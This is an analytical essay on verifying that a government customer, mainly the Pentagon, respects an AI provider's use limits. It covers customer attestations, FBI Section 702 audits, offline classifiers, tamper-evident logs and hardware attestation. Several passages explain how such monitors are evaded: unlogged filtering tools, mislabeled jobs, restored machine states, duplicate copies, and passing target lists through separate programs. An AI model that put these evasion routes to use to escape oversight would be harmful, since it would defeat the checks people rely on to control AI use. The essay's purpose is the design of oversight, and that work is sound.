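A provider that can't see how a customer uses its model could rely on someone who can. OpenAI already has the Pentagon's promise not to track Americans deliberately. It could also ask for a customer attestation, a signed statement from an official after the fact that, for example, nobody used the model to track Americans last year. The official might sign without checking anything. If the Pentagon's own inspectors audited the records, somebody would at least have looked at them. Outside inspectors would also be more independent, because the Pentagon couldn't fire them.

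Governments have used these methods for decades to control exported weapons, surveillance and nuclear material.

### Promises about exported weapons

The United States attaches conditions to the weapons it sells abroad. Under the Arms Export Control Act, a foreign government may use them for purposes such as self-defense and internal security, and it needs American permission to transfer them. Like Anthropic's red lines, these conditions are a supplier's limits on end use, but the United States is a superpower that can also cut off aid.

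When an American company exports sensitive military equipment, the buyer signs an end-use certificate. The State Department's version lists the goods, the country and the final user, and the signers promise not to resell or re-export the goods without American approval. The department can require the buyer's government to sign too. Because the certificate is signed before the goods ship, it contains no evidence of what the buyer later did with them. Smugglers have forged such certificates and bribed officials to sign genuine ones.

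The State Department checks some of these sales through its Blue Lantern program. Before a sale, embassy staff may confirm that the buyer exists and ordered the goods. Afterward, they may visit to see whether the goods arrived. State closes a few hundred cases a year, out of tens of thousands of license applications. Less than a third of the cases closed in fiscal 2025 ended unfavorably, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The share in fiscal 2021 was just under a third. An unfavorable result can mean that the buyer was a front company, or only that staff couldn't confirm the order. State picks sales with warning signs to check, so the rate of unfavorable results would probably be much lower across all exports.

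The Pentagon runs a similar program, Golden Sentry, for weapons that the US government itself sells or gives to other governments. For the most sensitive items, such as shoulder-fired antiaircraft missiles, Pentagon staff check serial numbers against a list and inspect the storage site. These inspections work well for detecting missing missiles but poorly for finding out whom soldiers have been shooting at. Inventories are even less suited to AI models, because a copy on an approved server looks the same whatever people ask it to do.

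The public can sometimes see a weapon being misused, but can't see an analyst misusing a model on a classified network. In 2018, Guatemala's government sent armed jeeps to the offices of a UN-backed anticorruption commission, where anyone in the street could see them. The United States had donated the jeeps for fighting drug trafficking.

Even when the Pentagon learns of a possible violation, the government often fails to follow up. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) reports that in February 2025 the Pentagon was tracking more than 150 incidents that might have violated the terms of arms transfers. The State Department, which decides which violations must be reported to Congress, had reported three since 2019. GAO found that State couldn't show it had decided whether most of the known incidents had to be reported. The department also hadn't shared its findings with the Pentagon staff abroad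 who could have acted on them. According to The Intercept (2025), those staff told GAO they used "professional judgment" to decide which incidents to pass on to State.

The checks work better when the government funds them. Early reviews by the Pentagon's inspector general found gaps in the tracking of sensitive weapons sent to Ukraine, but later reviews found a marked improvement after the United States added staff and inspections. Ukraine, however, was at war and badly wanted more weapons, so it had a strong reason to cooperate.

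### FBI searches for Americans' data

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect foreigners' messages, and those of Americans in contact with them, without a court order for each person. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). FBI staff can search the collected messages for an American's name or phone number.

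These searches resemble prompts to a military AI model because the search term alone rarely shows whether the search is allowed. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) describes rules that require the person searching to be looking for foreign intelligence, to have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and to word the search so that it retrieves little else. An auditor therefore needs to know about the case behind the search.

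The auditors of FBI searches have far better access than any AI provider. The FBI has its own audit office. Lawyers in the National Security Division, which is separate from the FBI but also part of the Justice Department, review searches too and must report breaches to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The court's judges decide each year whether to approve the search rules.

For several years after Congress passed Section 702 in 2008, Justice Department reviewers found no significant problems. From about 2016 they found a growing number of improper FBI searches. Many came from "batch jobs", in which one decision could launch thousands of searches. In 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's practices violated both the law and the Fourth Amendment. It also criticized the FBI for failing to record why staff had searched for Americans, which made the searches hard to audit.

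The FBI began requiring written reasons in 2019, but staff could pick one from a menu. In 2020 and 2021 the department still found serious violations, including searches for people arrested during the summer 2020 protests, members of Congress and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Some staff broke the rules without knowing it, because the FBI's systems searched Section 702 data unless the user opted out.

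In 2021 the FBI reversed that default, required a lawyer's approval for large batch jobs, and made staff explain searches for Americans in their own words. In April 2024 Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve nearly every search for an American in advance, and the Justice Department to audit every such search within 180 days.

Among the searches the department reviewed, the share that failed the basic standard fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, and to less than 1% in the year after the 2024 law. That year, the auditors reviewed about 9,089 searches for Americans and found that 127 broke a rule. Of these, 68 failed the basic standard, 37 of them because of typing errors. Only 18 lacked enough facts to justify the search.

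The FBI also ran far fewer searches. ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, counted 119,383 FBI searches for Americans in 2022, 57,094 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. ODNI counts a repeated search once, while the auditors' figure of 9,089 may include repeats. Some staff called the penalties for improper searches "FISA jail", and some FBI and Justice Department witnesses worried that staff were now skipping searches they ought to run.

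These audits also allow a rare comparison between self-reporting and inspection. The auditors found 127 improper searches, while FBI field offices reported four others themselves. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the offices had less reason to come forward when they knew that auditors would check every search. But GAO (2026) describes a similar weakness in the preliminary inquiries that the FBI calls assessments. The FBI relies on staff to report their own breaches in these inquiries, and it concedes that the resulting count is probably too low.

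### Searches outside the log

In August 2024, Justice Department officials learned that the FBI had a "filtering" tool that let staff search Section 702 data without anyone counting the searches, recording the reasons or getting approval. The department reported shutting it down in early 2025, according to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026). An unknown number of searches therefore never reached the auditors during much of the year in which they found so few problems. Goitein (2026), who works at the Brennan Center, told Congress that nobody knows how many Americans the FBI searched for this way or how many of those searches broke the rules.

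In March 2026 the surveillance court reportedly found that the FBI had been using a similar tool, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and that the NSA and CIA had such tools too. The American Prospect (2026), citing The New York Times, reported that the court ordered the agencies to "re-engineer" them. The opinion is still secret. The Brennan Center, which wants Congress to require warrants for these searches, describes "systemic violations", which may be harsher than the court's own description. The agencies may have believed that filtering didn't count as searching. If so, the dispute resembles the one over whether sorting data that the government already holds is "surveillance".

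The FBI's auditors had logs, clearances, case files and the backing of judges, which is close to the best access anyone could hope for. Once staff had to write down their reasons for a search, auditors could compare it with the facts meant to justify it. They could find a careless analyst or a search for thousands of donors, but they couldn't audit a tool that kept no record.

They could also miss searches that staff had mislabeled. In the year after the 2024 law, the department reviewed every search that the FBI labeled as being for an American, but only samples of the rest. Of 10,667 sampled searches, 64 were for Americans. Most of these looked like mistakes, but in an earlier case an FBI employee deliberately used the wrong label to avoid writing a reason. An inspector of military AI use would need to sample the work that the customer calls foreign or routine, since staff could easily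 give a prohibited job one of those labels.

The legal basis for all this is now uncertain. Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but existing court approvals remain valid until they run out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until March 17, 2027. As of November 18, Congress hadn't decided whether to renew the law through the annual defense bill. The 2024 law's requirement to audit every search for an American was also set to end by April 20, 2026, so an AI contract that relied on those audits could still be in force after the law stopped requiring them.

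### Checking one fact without seeing secrets

Nuclear inspectors have developed ways to check a single fact about an object they aren't allowed to examine. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles while covers hid the design. If the host said an object wasn't a warhead, inspectors could check it with a neutron detector. These inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed.

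An "information barrier" reveals even less. A sealed device measures an object's radiation, compares the result with an agreed threshold and shows the inspector only a green or red light. The host may fear that the device stores secrets, and the inspector may fear that the host has rigged it. One solution is to build several devices and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart.

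In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that never records the secret measurement. The inspector starts with a reference warhead known to be real, perhaps taken from a deployed missile. If firing neutrons through it would add 300 counts to one detector and 450 to another, the host secretly loads the detectors with 700 and 550 counts in advance. If a second warhead matches the reference, both detectors end at 1,000, and the inspector learns nothing about the design. The inspector also chooses at random which set of detectors to use on each warhead, so a host who had adjusted one set to fit a fake would have a good chance of being caught.

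These methods work only on objects inspectors know about. Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and missed its secret weapons program. The FBI's auditors had a similar problem with the filtering tool.

### What an AI version would contain

An attestation about a military AI model should be specific enough for an inspector to prove it wrong. "We complied with the contract" is nearly worthless, because the Pentagon and the provider may disagree about what counts as surveillance. A more useful statement, covering a fixed period, would contain:

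- every network, contractor platform and software tool that could send requests to the model, including any that kept no log
- how many jobs processed records about people in the United States, roughly how many people those records covered, and the legal authority for each job
- every weapon connected to the model, and how a person approves its strikes
- any breaches or unresolved cases that the customer found
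- the name of the official who signed, and what that official checked.

Much of this would be secret, so the provider might receive only short answers. A cleared inspector could read the full statement, compare it with the logs and answer the provider's questions with a yes or no. One question might be whether any job had processed the records of more than 1,000 Americans without a court order. The Pentagon wouldn't have to reveal whose records they were or why it wanted them. This follows the principle of the information barrier, but a person would have to do the checking because it can require interpreting a legal memo, which an instrument such as a neutron detector can't do.

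The software could also have analysts enter reasons, as the FBI's now does. Before running a large job on personal records, an analyst would write down whose records they were, where they came from and why the job was necessary. The log would then include many of the facts that a prompt leaves out. Requiring a reason with every prompt would frustrate analysts, and they would soon paste in the same sentence each time. The FBI's menu of ready-made reasons had a similar weakness.

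The idea wouldn't be new to the Pentagon. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the Pentagon's NSA already requires its lawyers to approve searches of messages collected under Section 702 for information about an American, based on a written statement of facts.

An inspector couldn't read every job, and a random sample would be much better at finding widespread carelessness than at finding one secret program. Suppose an inspector draws 300 jobs from a million and finds none that are prohibited. That gives about 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the jobs are prohibited, but there could still be nearly 10,000 of them. If there were 100, the sample would miss them all about 97% of the time. The inspector would need to draw about 30,000 jobs for a 95% chance of including even one, and would then have to recognize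 it. It would make more sense to start with the largest jobs, those that used domestic databases, and those that came through newly added tools.

None of this helps if the logs are incomplete, a problem that signed reports from chips might partly solve.

It also matters who employs the inspector. The Pentagon's inspector general, GAO, or a cleared auditing firm that both sides agreed on in the contract could do the inspection. An outside firm would need a right to see the records and protection from being dismissed for embarrassing findings. It would also need permission to tell the provider the result, because otherwise the provider would pay for an inspection and learn nothing from it.

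### The White House Accord's auditors

The leading AI companies will soon have outside auditors, but to monitor model safety rather than to detect prohibited uses. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company later agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by December 31, and to have minimum standards for its safety controls in place by January 31, 2027. The companies haven't agreed on a date for the auditors to finish their work.

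The published commitments cover the safety of the models and the companies' controls over them, but not how customers use the models. An auditor could examine whether Claude helps people make biological weapons without examining how the Pentagon uses Claude Gov.

Anthropic has no Pentagon prompts to give an auditor, who would need the Pentagon's permission to see them. Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's side of the dispute with Anthropic, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the deadlines, so the Pentagon would have a say in any attempt to extend the audits to its own networks.

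With the right clearances, the auditors could still check whether OpenAI's classifiers run on the classified network, who reads the alerts and how many remain unresolved. This would test OpenAI's claim that it can verify its red lines, but OpenAI would have to include it in the auditors' assignment, and the government would have to agree. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the Accord binding. Doing so would give Congress or the administration a chance to add end use to it.

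### Whether to trust internal oversight

Internal inspectors can open case files, question analysts and read secret legal memos, so they can see things that no provider is likely to see. They also avoid the security risk of sending military prompts to a company. The FBI's record shows that they will criticize their own government, sometimes in very embarrassing ways. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General credits oversight with exposing the FBI's improper searches and prompting the reforms, and the figures mostly support this. OpenAI can fairly argue that a customer supervised this way needs less monitoring by its supplier.

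But the people under inspection often control the inspectors' budgets. The FBI's audit office has never had enough staff, with more than a dozen positions consistently vacant. In March 2025 the FBI told the office that it would become part of another division, and its head resigned the next month.

The Pentagon has made deeper cuts to the office that oversees weapons testing. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programs on one of the Pentagon's fast tracks for new weapons. According to Military Times (2026), GAO concluded that the cuts made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented flaws, though it found no confirmed case. The cuts matter for OpenAI's contract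 because it relies on the Pentagon's own requirement to test autonomous weapons rigorously.

Internal inspectors also enforce the government's rules, so they could approve a lawful use that crosses Anthropic's red line. The contract would have to require them to check for breaches of the company's terms as well as the law. The Pentagon has little reason to accept that requirement after insisting on "any lawful use".

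Internal audits are therefore a fairly reliable check on careless or dishonest analysts. Most of the FBI's improper searches after the 2024 law were small mistakes, and its auditors caught them. Audits are much less reliable when senior officials want the program being audited. The FBI's filtering tool was not the work of a rogue analyst, and the department that was supposed to be checking seems to have approved the tool that reportedly followed it.

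## Monitors inside a closed network and hardware proof that they run

An inspector who arrives later must rely on the records the customer kept. A provider could instead ship the model with a monitor that every request passes through, even on an air-gapped network. The provider would still need some assurance that the customer hadn't switched the monitor off. Modern chips can provide part of that assurance by signing a statement of which software they are running.

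### A monitor with no outside connection

A monitor inside a closed network would use a classifier, running on the customer's own machines, to score each request. A log would store the requests, outputs and scores. A reviewer with a security clearance would read the alerts inside the network, and every few months someone would carry a short report out to the provider.

Running a classifier offline isn't hard. Microsoft's *AI Guardrails Implementation in a Disconnected Environment* describes how engineers chose Llama-Guard-3-1B, a small open model from Meta, for networks where Microsoft's cloud-based filter couldn't run. It typically took 0.02 seconds per check, wrongly flagged 0.61% of harmless requests, and missed 19% of harmful ones. A larger version of the same model raised fewer false alarms but missed 38% of harmful requests.

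Those error rates are weak evidence of how well a monitor would detect government surveillance or military targeting, because the main test set had no category for either. It covered eight kinds of misuse, including fraud, drugs and hate speech. A provider could supply a better monitor, such as a large language model that reads a whole job at once, since a customer with enough hardware to run Gemini or Claude could probably run that too.

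The log needs protection from editing. Usually, each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short code computed from the entry's contents, and it changes if anyone alters even one letter. If someone rewrites entry 200, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 201.

A person who controlled the machine could alter a log entry and recompute every later hash, so the provider needs a copy of the latest one. That hash is only about 64 characters long and reveals practically nothing about the prompts. Once the copy has left the network, any change to the earlier entries would create a mismatch that an inspector with access to the log could find. But a hash chain can't reveal a request that was never logged.

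A minimal report to the provider might contain:

- the dates it covers and the number of log entries
- the latest hash
- the number of alerts under each rule, and how many the reviewer closed or left open
- the versions of the model and classifier that ran
- the reviewer's signature.

Rounding these totals and reporting them three months late would make them less likely to reveal a coming operation, but the delay would also mean that the provider learned of a serious breach months after it happened.

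Some of the tools needed for monitoring are already available on closed networks. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* lists audit logging, alerting, usage quotas and a small Gemini model among the services covered at the Pentagon's Secret level. The list doesn't mean that anyone uses the monitoring tools to look for prohibited uses, or that Google receives the results.

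### What a disconnected monitor misses

A provider can update the classifier on its own service within hours of discovering a new trick. On a closed network, someone has to carry the update in, and the customer has to install it. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* give customers who run the system themselves 30 days to install each new release. These are standard terms, and the Pentagon may have negotiated different ones. TD Bank went years without adding a monitoring scenario, so a provider would want a deadline and a way to check that the customer met it.

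The provider's investigators also lose most of their feedback. On a public service, they can read an alert, find related accounts and use what they learn to improve the classifier. The reviewer inside a closed network may learn just as much from an alert but can't send the prompt to the provider. If the quarterly report shows no alerts under the surveillance rule, the provider can't tell whether nobody broke the rule or the classifier doesn't work. The provider could include invented surveillance tasks with each update and have the software report how many the monitor caught, which would at least expose a classifier that didn't work at all.

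A local monitor also lacks data from other customers. If Anthropic found people on its public service disguising surveillance work as market research, the monitor on a classified network couldn't be adjusted to detect that disguise until its next update. Anthropic would receive information from the classified network only if the government released it.

### How a chip identifies its software

Hardware attestation is a cryptographically signed report from a chip about the software it is running. Details differ between manufacturers, but a typical check works like this:

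1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip and publishes a certificate that lets others recognize its signatures.
2. The provider prepares the approved software, including the program that runs the model and the monitor. It publishes the software's hash, which serves as a reference value.
3. When the machine starts, the hardware computes the hash of the software it has loaded. Engineers call this a measurement.
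4. A verifier sends the machine a random number that it has never used before.
5. The chip signs the measurement and the random number together.
6. The verifier checks the signature and the number, then compares the measurement with the reference value.

The random number prevents the customer from recording a valid answer and replaying it later. If the customer removes the monitor, the measurement no longer matches the reference value.

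The software runs in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected part of the machine that even its administrator isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. Running software this way is called confidential computing. Without this protection, an administrator could change the program right after it was measured, which would make the signed measurement of little use.

The provider can also use attestation to control who runs the model. In Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the provider delivers the model's weights in encrypted form, so the customer cannot use them without a decryption key. A key service releases that key only after the machine proves that it has the approved software and hardware.

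### Carrying the proof across an air gap

The key service and the verifier can both run inside the closed network, so attestation doesn't require an internet connection. The verifier still needs up-to-date reference values and a list of certificates that the manufacturer has revoked. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product that stores this information on the customer's premises, including for air-gapped systems.

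That setup gives proof to a verifier inside the network. To get proof to the provider outside, a courier could carry in a disk with a fresh random number and bring back the chip's signed answer. The provider shouldn't hand over a year's worth of numbers in advance, because the customer could have the chip sign them all on the first day and then replace the software.

A visit every three months would prove only that the approved software was running at four moments in the year. To cover the time between visits, the software could create a signing key inside the enclave when it starts. The chip's signed report would confirm that the key belongs to the approved software, which would use it to sign every log entry. Anyone who replaced the software would lose the key, so an unbroken series of signed entries would show that the approved software wrote them all. After a restart, the machine would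 create a new key and repeat attestation.

The same program could log each request before releasing an answer, and number the entries so that a missing entry would leave a gap. With all of these measures in place, the provider could learn that the approved model ran, that the monitor was attached, and that the log contained every request to that copy of the model.

The hardware proof covers only that copy of the system. The customer could save the machine's state, question the model, and then restore the saved state so that the log showed no trace of the questions. It could also run a duplicate. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) treats protection against copying, and proof that a system hasn't been returned to an earlier state, as important for AI governance. A hardware counter that can only go up would help with restored states. For duplicates, the provider could require the key service to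 record every release of the decryption key, so that an inspector could count the running copies.

The Pentagon would probably insist on controlling the key service. If Anthropic had to approve each release of the key, it could stop Claude from restarting during a war. The White House memorandum NSPM-11 directs agencies not to leave that kind of power with a company. In Nvidia's design, the provider loads the key and the release rules into a service on the customer's premises, so the model can restart without outside approval. But an administrator who tampered with that service could release the key to unapproved software.

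### Systems already in use

Companies already sell most of this technology, but usually to keep the provider from seeing the customer's prompts.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, is a well-known example. Apple publishes the software its servers run, and the phone sends a request only to a server whose measurement matches a published version. This is meant to let users confirm that Apple keeps none of their data. A provider could use the same kind of check to confirm that a customer's server keeps a log.

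Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design that can protect both the customer's data and the model's weights, including on a customer's own premises. It recommends letting all parties read the enclave's source code. If the build process is fully reproducible, each party can also compile the code and check that it gets an identical program. The Pentagon could then confirm that a monitor wasn't secretly sending prompts to the model's provider.

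The design would have to change before it could detect prohibited uses. Its enclave program may process prompts only as needed to run the model, which rules out a monitor that logs them. The customer would have to agree to the monitor, so a provider couldn't use the technology to monitor a customer who refuses.

Nvidia's published design for running companies' models on customers' servers has a similar gap. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* lets the customer control the logs and decide how long to keep them, and it rules out provider access to operational logs. A provider that adopted this design unchanged would protect its weights better, but it would learn no more from the logs than Anthropic learns from the risk scores that Claude Gov records.

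In April 2026, the cloud company Cirrascale announced that it would offer Google's Gemini on a single server with eight Nvidia chips, fully disconnected from Google. According to VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), the model stays in memory that is erased when the power goes off. If someone tampers with the protections, the server shuts down and must be returned to one of the companies. To get updates, the customer can connect briefly to Google over a private line or swap the server for a new one.

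Without some changes, this system would be poor at detecting prohibited uses. By default, it deletes users' inputs at the end of each session. If customers choose to pay a flat fee per server, Google might not learn how many tokens they used. A commander might also object to a server that can disable itself, although a bank would probably see that as a benefit.

*Security Model*, from the AI company Cohere, describes another working service. Customers don't have to trust Cohere, which runs the service, but they do have to trust the hardware makers because some of the low-level software is closed to inspection. Attestation can confirm that this software is genuine, but not that it is free of flaws.

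If such services become the norm, as the essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* predicts, providers could also lose the ability to see what their commercial customers do. The essay notes that a provider couldn't read users' queries even under a subpoena. The investigations that caught weapons developers using Claude depended on records that such a service would hide unless the provider put a monitor inside the enclave.

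### What it costs

Confidential computing slows a model down, but estimates of how much vary widely. Nvidia advertises 98% of normal performance in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, measured the delay between tokens on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Confidential computing could increase that delay by as little as 1% with software adapted to it. With ordinary software, the increase was about 30% on a busy server and over 100% on one with few simultaneous users.

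The difference arises because the chip computes at full speed but has to encrypt the data it exchanges with the rest of the machine. A server that handles many requests together spreads that overhead among them. Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, which sells confidential AI hosting, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the delay, but they generally ran each test only once. A delay of this size would hardly matter for translating documents overnight, though it might for tracking incoming missiles.

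Proving that a monitor ran also seems to take little computing time. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) put a safety filter in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. For each response, the enclave could produce a signed document containing the measurement of the filter program and a hash of the request and response. A user can check the document offline in about 5 milliseconds.

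The researchers then tried to cheat the check by modifying the filter's code 10 times and altering the signed document and the response 100 times each. It caught every attempt. Running in the enclave made the filter and the responses about 25% to 38% slower. The server cost 18.5 times as much as a basic one, but still only 19 cents an hour.

A valid proof shows that a monitor ran, but the monitor may still miss much of what it should catch. In the same experiment, one of the filters, a version of Llama Guard, caught only 54% of the unsafe content. Jin and colleagues also warn that someone who can read the filter's code can look for ways around it. A provider could encrypt the classifier to prevent that, but the Pentagon would then have to run a monitor whose rules it couldn't inspect.

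*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for linking a model to its safety tests. An enclave runs the tests and publishes a signed result containing hashes of the model and the tests. When the model later answers a user, another signed document shows that the answer came from the same model. The auditors that AI companies are hiring under the White House Accord could use this method to show that the model on a classified network is the one they examined.

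Their prototype ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 at fewer than two tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary AI chip, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of 12 cents. Most of the difference arose because the enclave technology they chose didn't support AI chips, so the model ran on general-purpose processors. They expected suitable chips to bring the extra cost down to as little as five times the normal price, and Verma and Drean's later measurements suggest that it could be much lower.

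### Checking which model produced an answer

A customer might secretly replace the approved model with a retrained version that refuses fewer requests. Attestation would catch this if it measured the weights as well as the program that loads them, because retraining changes the weights and therefore their hash.

The check is harder when customers are allowed to retrain the model. Google's standard terms for air-gapped customers let them adapt Google's models with their own data, and bar Google from accessing the adapted model without permission. Google couldn't publish a reference value for a model it had never seen. The enclave could record that the customer started from an approved model and used an approved training program, but the customer's data might still have taught the model to do something Google forbids.

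Providers already sign some of what their models produce. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Anthropic signs Claude's recorded reasoning so that it can recognize the text when a customer's software sends it back. Google does something similar for Gemini, including for tool calls, and one version rejects a request if a required signature is missing. Outsiders can't use these signatures to verify where an answer came from. None of the four companies Ansari studied sold a signed certificate covering a model's whole process from input to output.

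An inspector inside the network could also check, without special chips, whether the logged answers came from the right model. She could take 100 random prompts from the log, run them on a trusted copy of the model with the same settings, and compare the new answers with the logged ones. She would need to allow for some mismatch, because small differences in how computers round numbers can change a few words. If most of the answers were completely different, the customer had probably used another model. She couldn't test prompts that the customer had left out of the log.

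A zero-knowledge proof would not require trusting the chip. It is a mathematical proof that a computation was carried out correctly, which others can check without seeing the secret data. The Pentagon could use one to prove that a particular model had produced a particular answer without revealing the prompt or the answer.

Researchers have done this for small models, but MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* says the technique slows a model down by several orders of magnitude. With a 1,000-fold slowdown, an answer that normally takes 10 seconds would take almost three hours. The Pentagon could limit the slowdown by proving only a random sample of answers. Ansari still estimates that the technique is five to ten years away for the largest models.

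### Why proof of software isn't proof of purpose

The main objection to relying on attestation doesn't depend on its cost or security:

1. Attestation identifies the software that a machine ran.
2. Whether a use is prohibited depends on its purpose and circumstances, such as whose data it is and who approves a strike.
3. The same software can serve both permitted and prohibited purposes.
4. Therefore, attestation alone can't certify that a use was permitted.

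Hardware proof can confirm that an approved model and monitor are running, but not what the model is being used for. An approved copy of Claude, with an approved monitor, can sort the phone records of volunteers or of protesters, and the chip will sign the same measurement in both cases. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) similarly argues that knowing an AI agent runs on verified hardware is "insufficient, for governance purposes."

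Attestation can still make other evidence more reliable. If an inspector finds no sign of domestic surveillance in a log, attestation gives them less reason to suspect that someone edited it. If the FBI's search systems had returned results only through a program that logged every search, staff couldn't have used the filtering tool without leaving a record.

The third premise is also weaker for specialized software. A general chatbot can serve almost any purpose, but software that only answers questions about helicopter repair can't easily be used to run a surveillance program. The provider may therefore be able to answer the objection by having the attested software enforce narrower rules as a proxy for purpose.

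### Testing the narrower rules

The enclave could accept only requests signed by an approved application, such as the helicopter repair program or a payroll assistant. This would work well if every approved application were narrow. But intelligence analysts want a general tool, and approving a single chat window would allow nearly any request.

Even a fairly narrow application can serve a prohibited use. A translation program could process intercepted messages from Iranian officers and then private messages between Americans. The hardware's measurement of the program would stay the same, because the customer would have changed only the database that supplies the messages.

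A limit on token volume addresses mass surveillance more directly. Suppose a program needs 2,000 tokens to profile each person, and the enclave allows an office 10 million tokens a day. The office could profile at most 5,000 people a day, so a million profiles would take 200 days. The same limit would also prevent a legitimate office from translating a large captured archive quickly, and it wouldn't restrict a matching script that the office ran without the model.

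The limit would be more practical if it triggered a review instead of blocking the work. Above 10 million tokens, the software could require a second official's signature and a written reason, much as the FBI now requires a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. An urgent job could then go ahead, and the reviewer would know which jobs to read first.

A required human sign-off is the most promising rule for weapons. Suppose the model can send an order to a drone only through the attested program, and the program holds every attack order until an officer signs it with a smart card. The log would then show whether anyone approved the strike, a fact that prompts usually leave out. It would also show the time of each approval, so a reviewer could notice an officer who approved 50 targets in two minutes.

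The signature would prove that someone used the officer's card, not that the officer had thought about the target. The customer could also get around the rule fairly simply by asking the model for a ranked list of targets as ordinary text and having a separate program pass the list to the drones. The attested software would then have no attack order to hold. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover every program that receives the model's output, and some of those might run on machines without attestation.

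All these rules work better if the contract adopts them as the actual prohibition. Enforcing "No mass domestic surveillance" requires a judgment about purpose and scale. Software can enforce a rule such as "No job may process records on more than 5,000 people without a second official's signature", at least if it can count the people, and an inspector can check compliance. The provider would give up some protection, because surveillance of 4,000 people would comply without a second signature. The Pentagon would also have to agree to the limits.

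Ansari's ratings are similarly mixed. Of 20 ways to govern AI models in use, 15 rely on technology that companies already sell. But against a government that runs the model itself and wants to evade the controls, Ansari rated none adequate, three partial (attestation, signed tool calls and rate limits) and 17 inadequate. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgment, although a second person checked a sample of the readiness scores and largely agreed.

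### When the customer owns the machine

Attestation is most convincing when the person who might cheat can't touch the hardware. An owner can study a chip in a laboratory, interfere with it while it runs, or try to extract its signing key. With that key, the owner could sign a false report that the monitor was running. Nvidia states that its protections don't cover physical attacks or side channels (signals such as power use or timing that can reveal secrets). Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report that calls for physical protection when an enclave holds the most dangerous models.

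The Pentagon would be an unusually capable chip owner because it has the money and expertise to attack a chip and can keep outsiders away from its buildings. The manufacturers it might have to fool or persuade are mostly American companies, and one of them, Nvidia, has its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concluded that attestation on AI chips still needed research before a regulator could depend on it, even without assuming an adversary this strong.

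The provider and the customer could make cheating harder by using chips from two manufacturers, so that a forger would have to defeat both. They could also put the machines in a data center that a third company runs, fit each machine with seals that show whether anyone has opened it, and let cleared inspectors choose machines at random to examine.

Imperfect attestation could still be useful. An office that wants to get around the rules today may only need to leave logging off, which one administrator can do and later call an oversight. Forging a chip's signature would take a team of specialists acting knowingly, and any of them might report it to an inspector general. Like the FBI's audits, attestation is therefore more useful against carelessness and local rule-breaking than against a program backed by senior officials.

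### Open models

Almost none of these safeguards work for open-weight models, because their weights aren't encrypted, so the developer has no key to withhold from a customer who removes the monitor. Ansari notes that a model running on a private machine with no network supervision has no shared monitoring system. *The Open-Weight Paradox* expresses hope that chips will one day enforce rules on whatever model they run, but acknowledges that most hardware can't yet do so.

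The Pentagon could choose to run an open model inside an attested enclave with a monitor, which might help its own auditors, but the model's developer couldn't require it to. Open models also weaken the evidence from monitoring closed ones. An office could use Gemini for the permitted parts of a job and an open model for the part that Google forbids. Google's monitor would not record the forbidden part, even if it worked perfectly and kept a complete log of Gemini's use.
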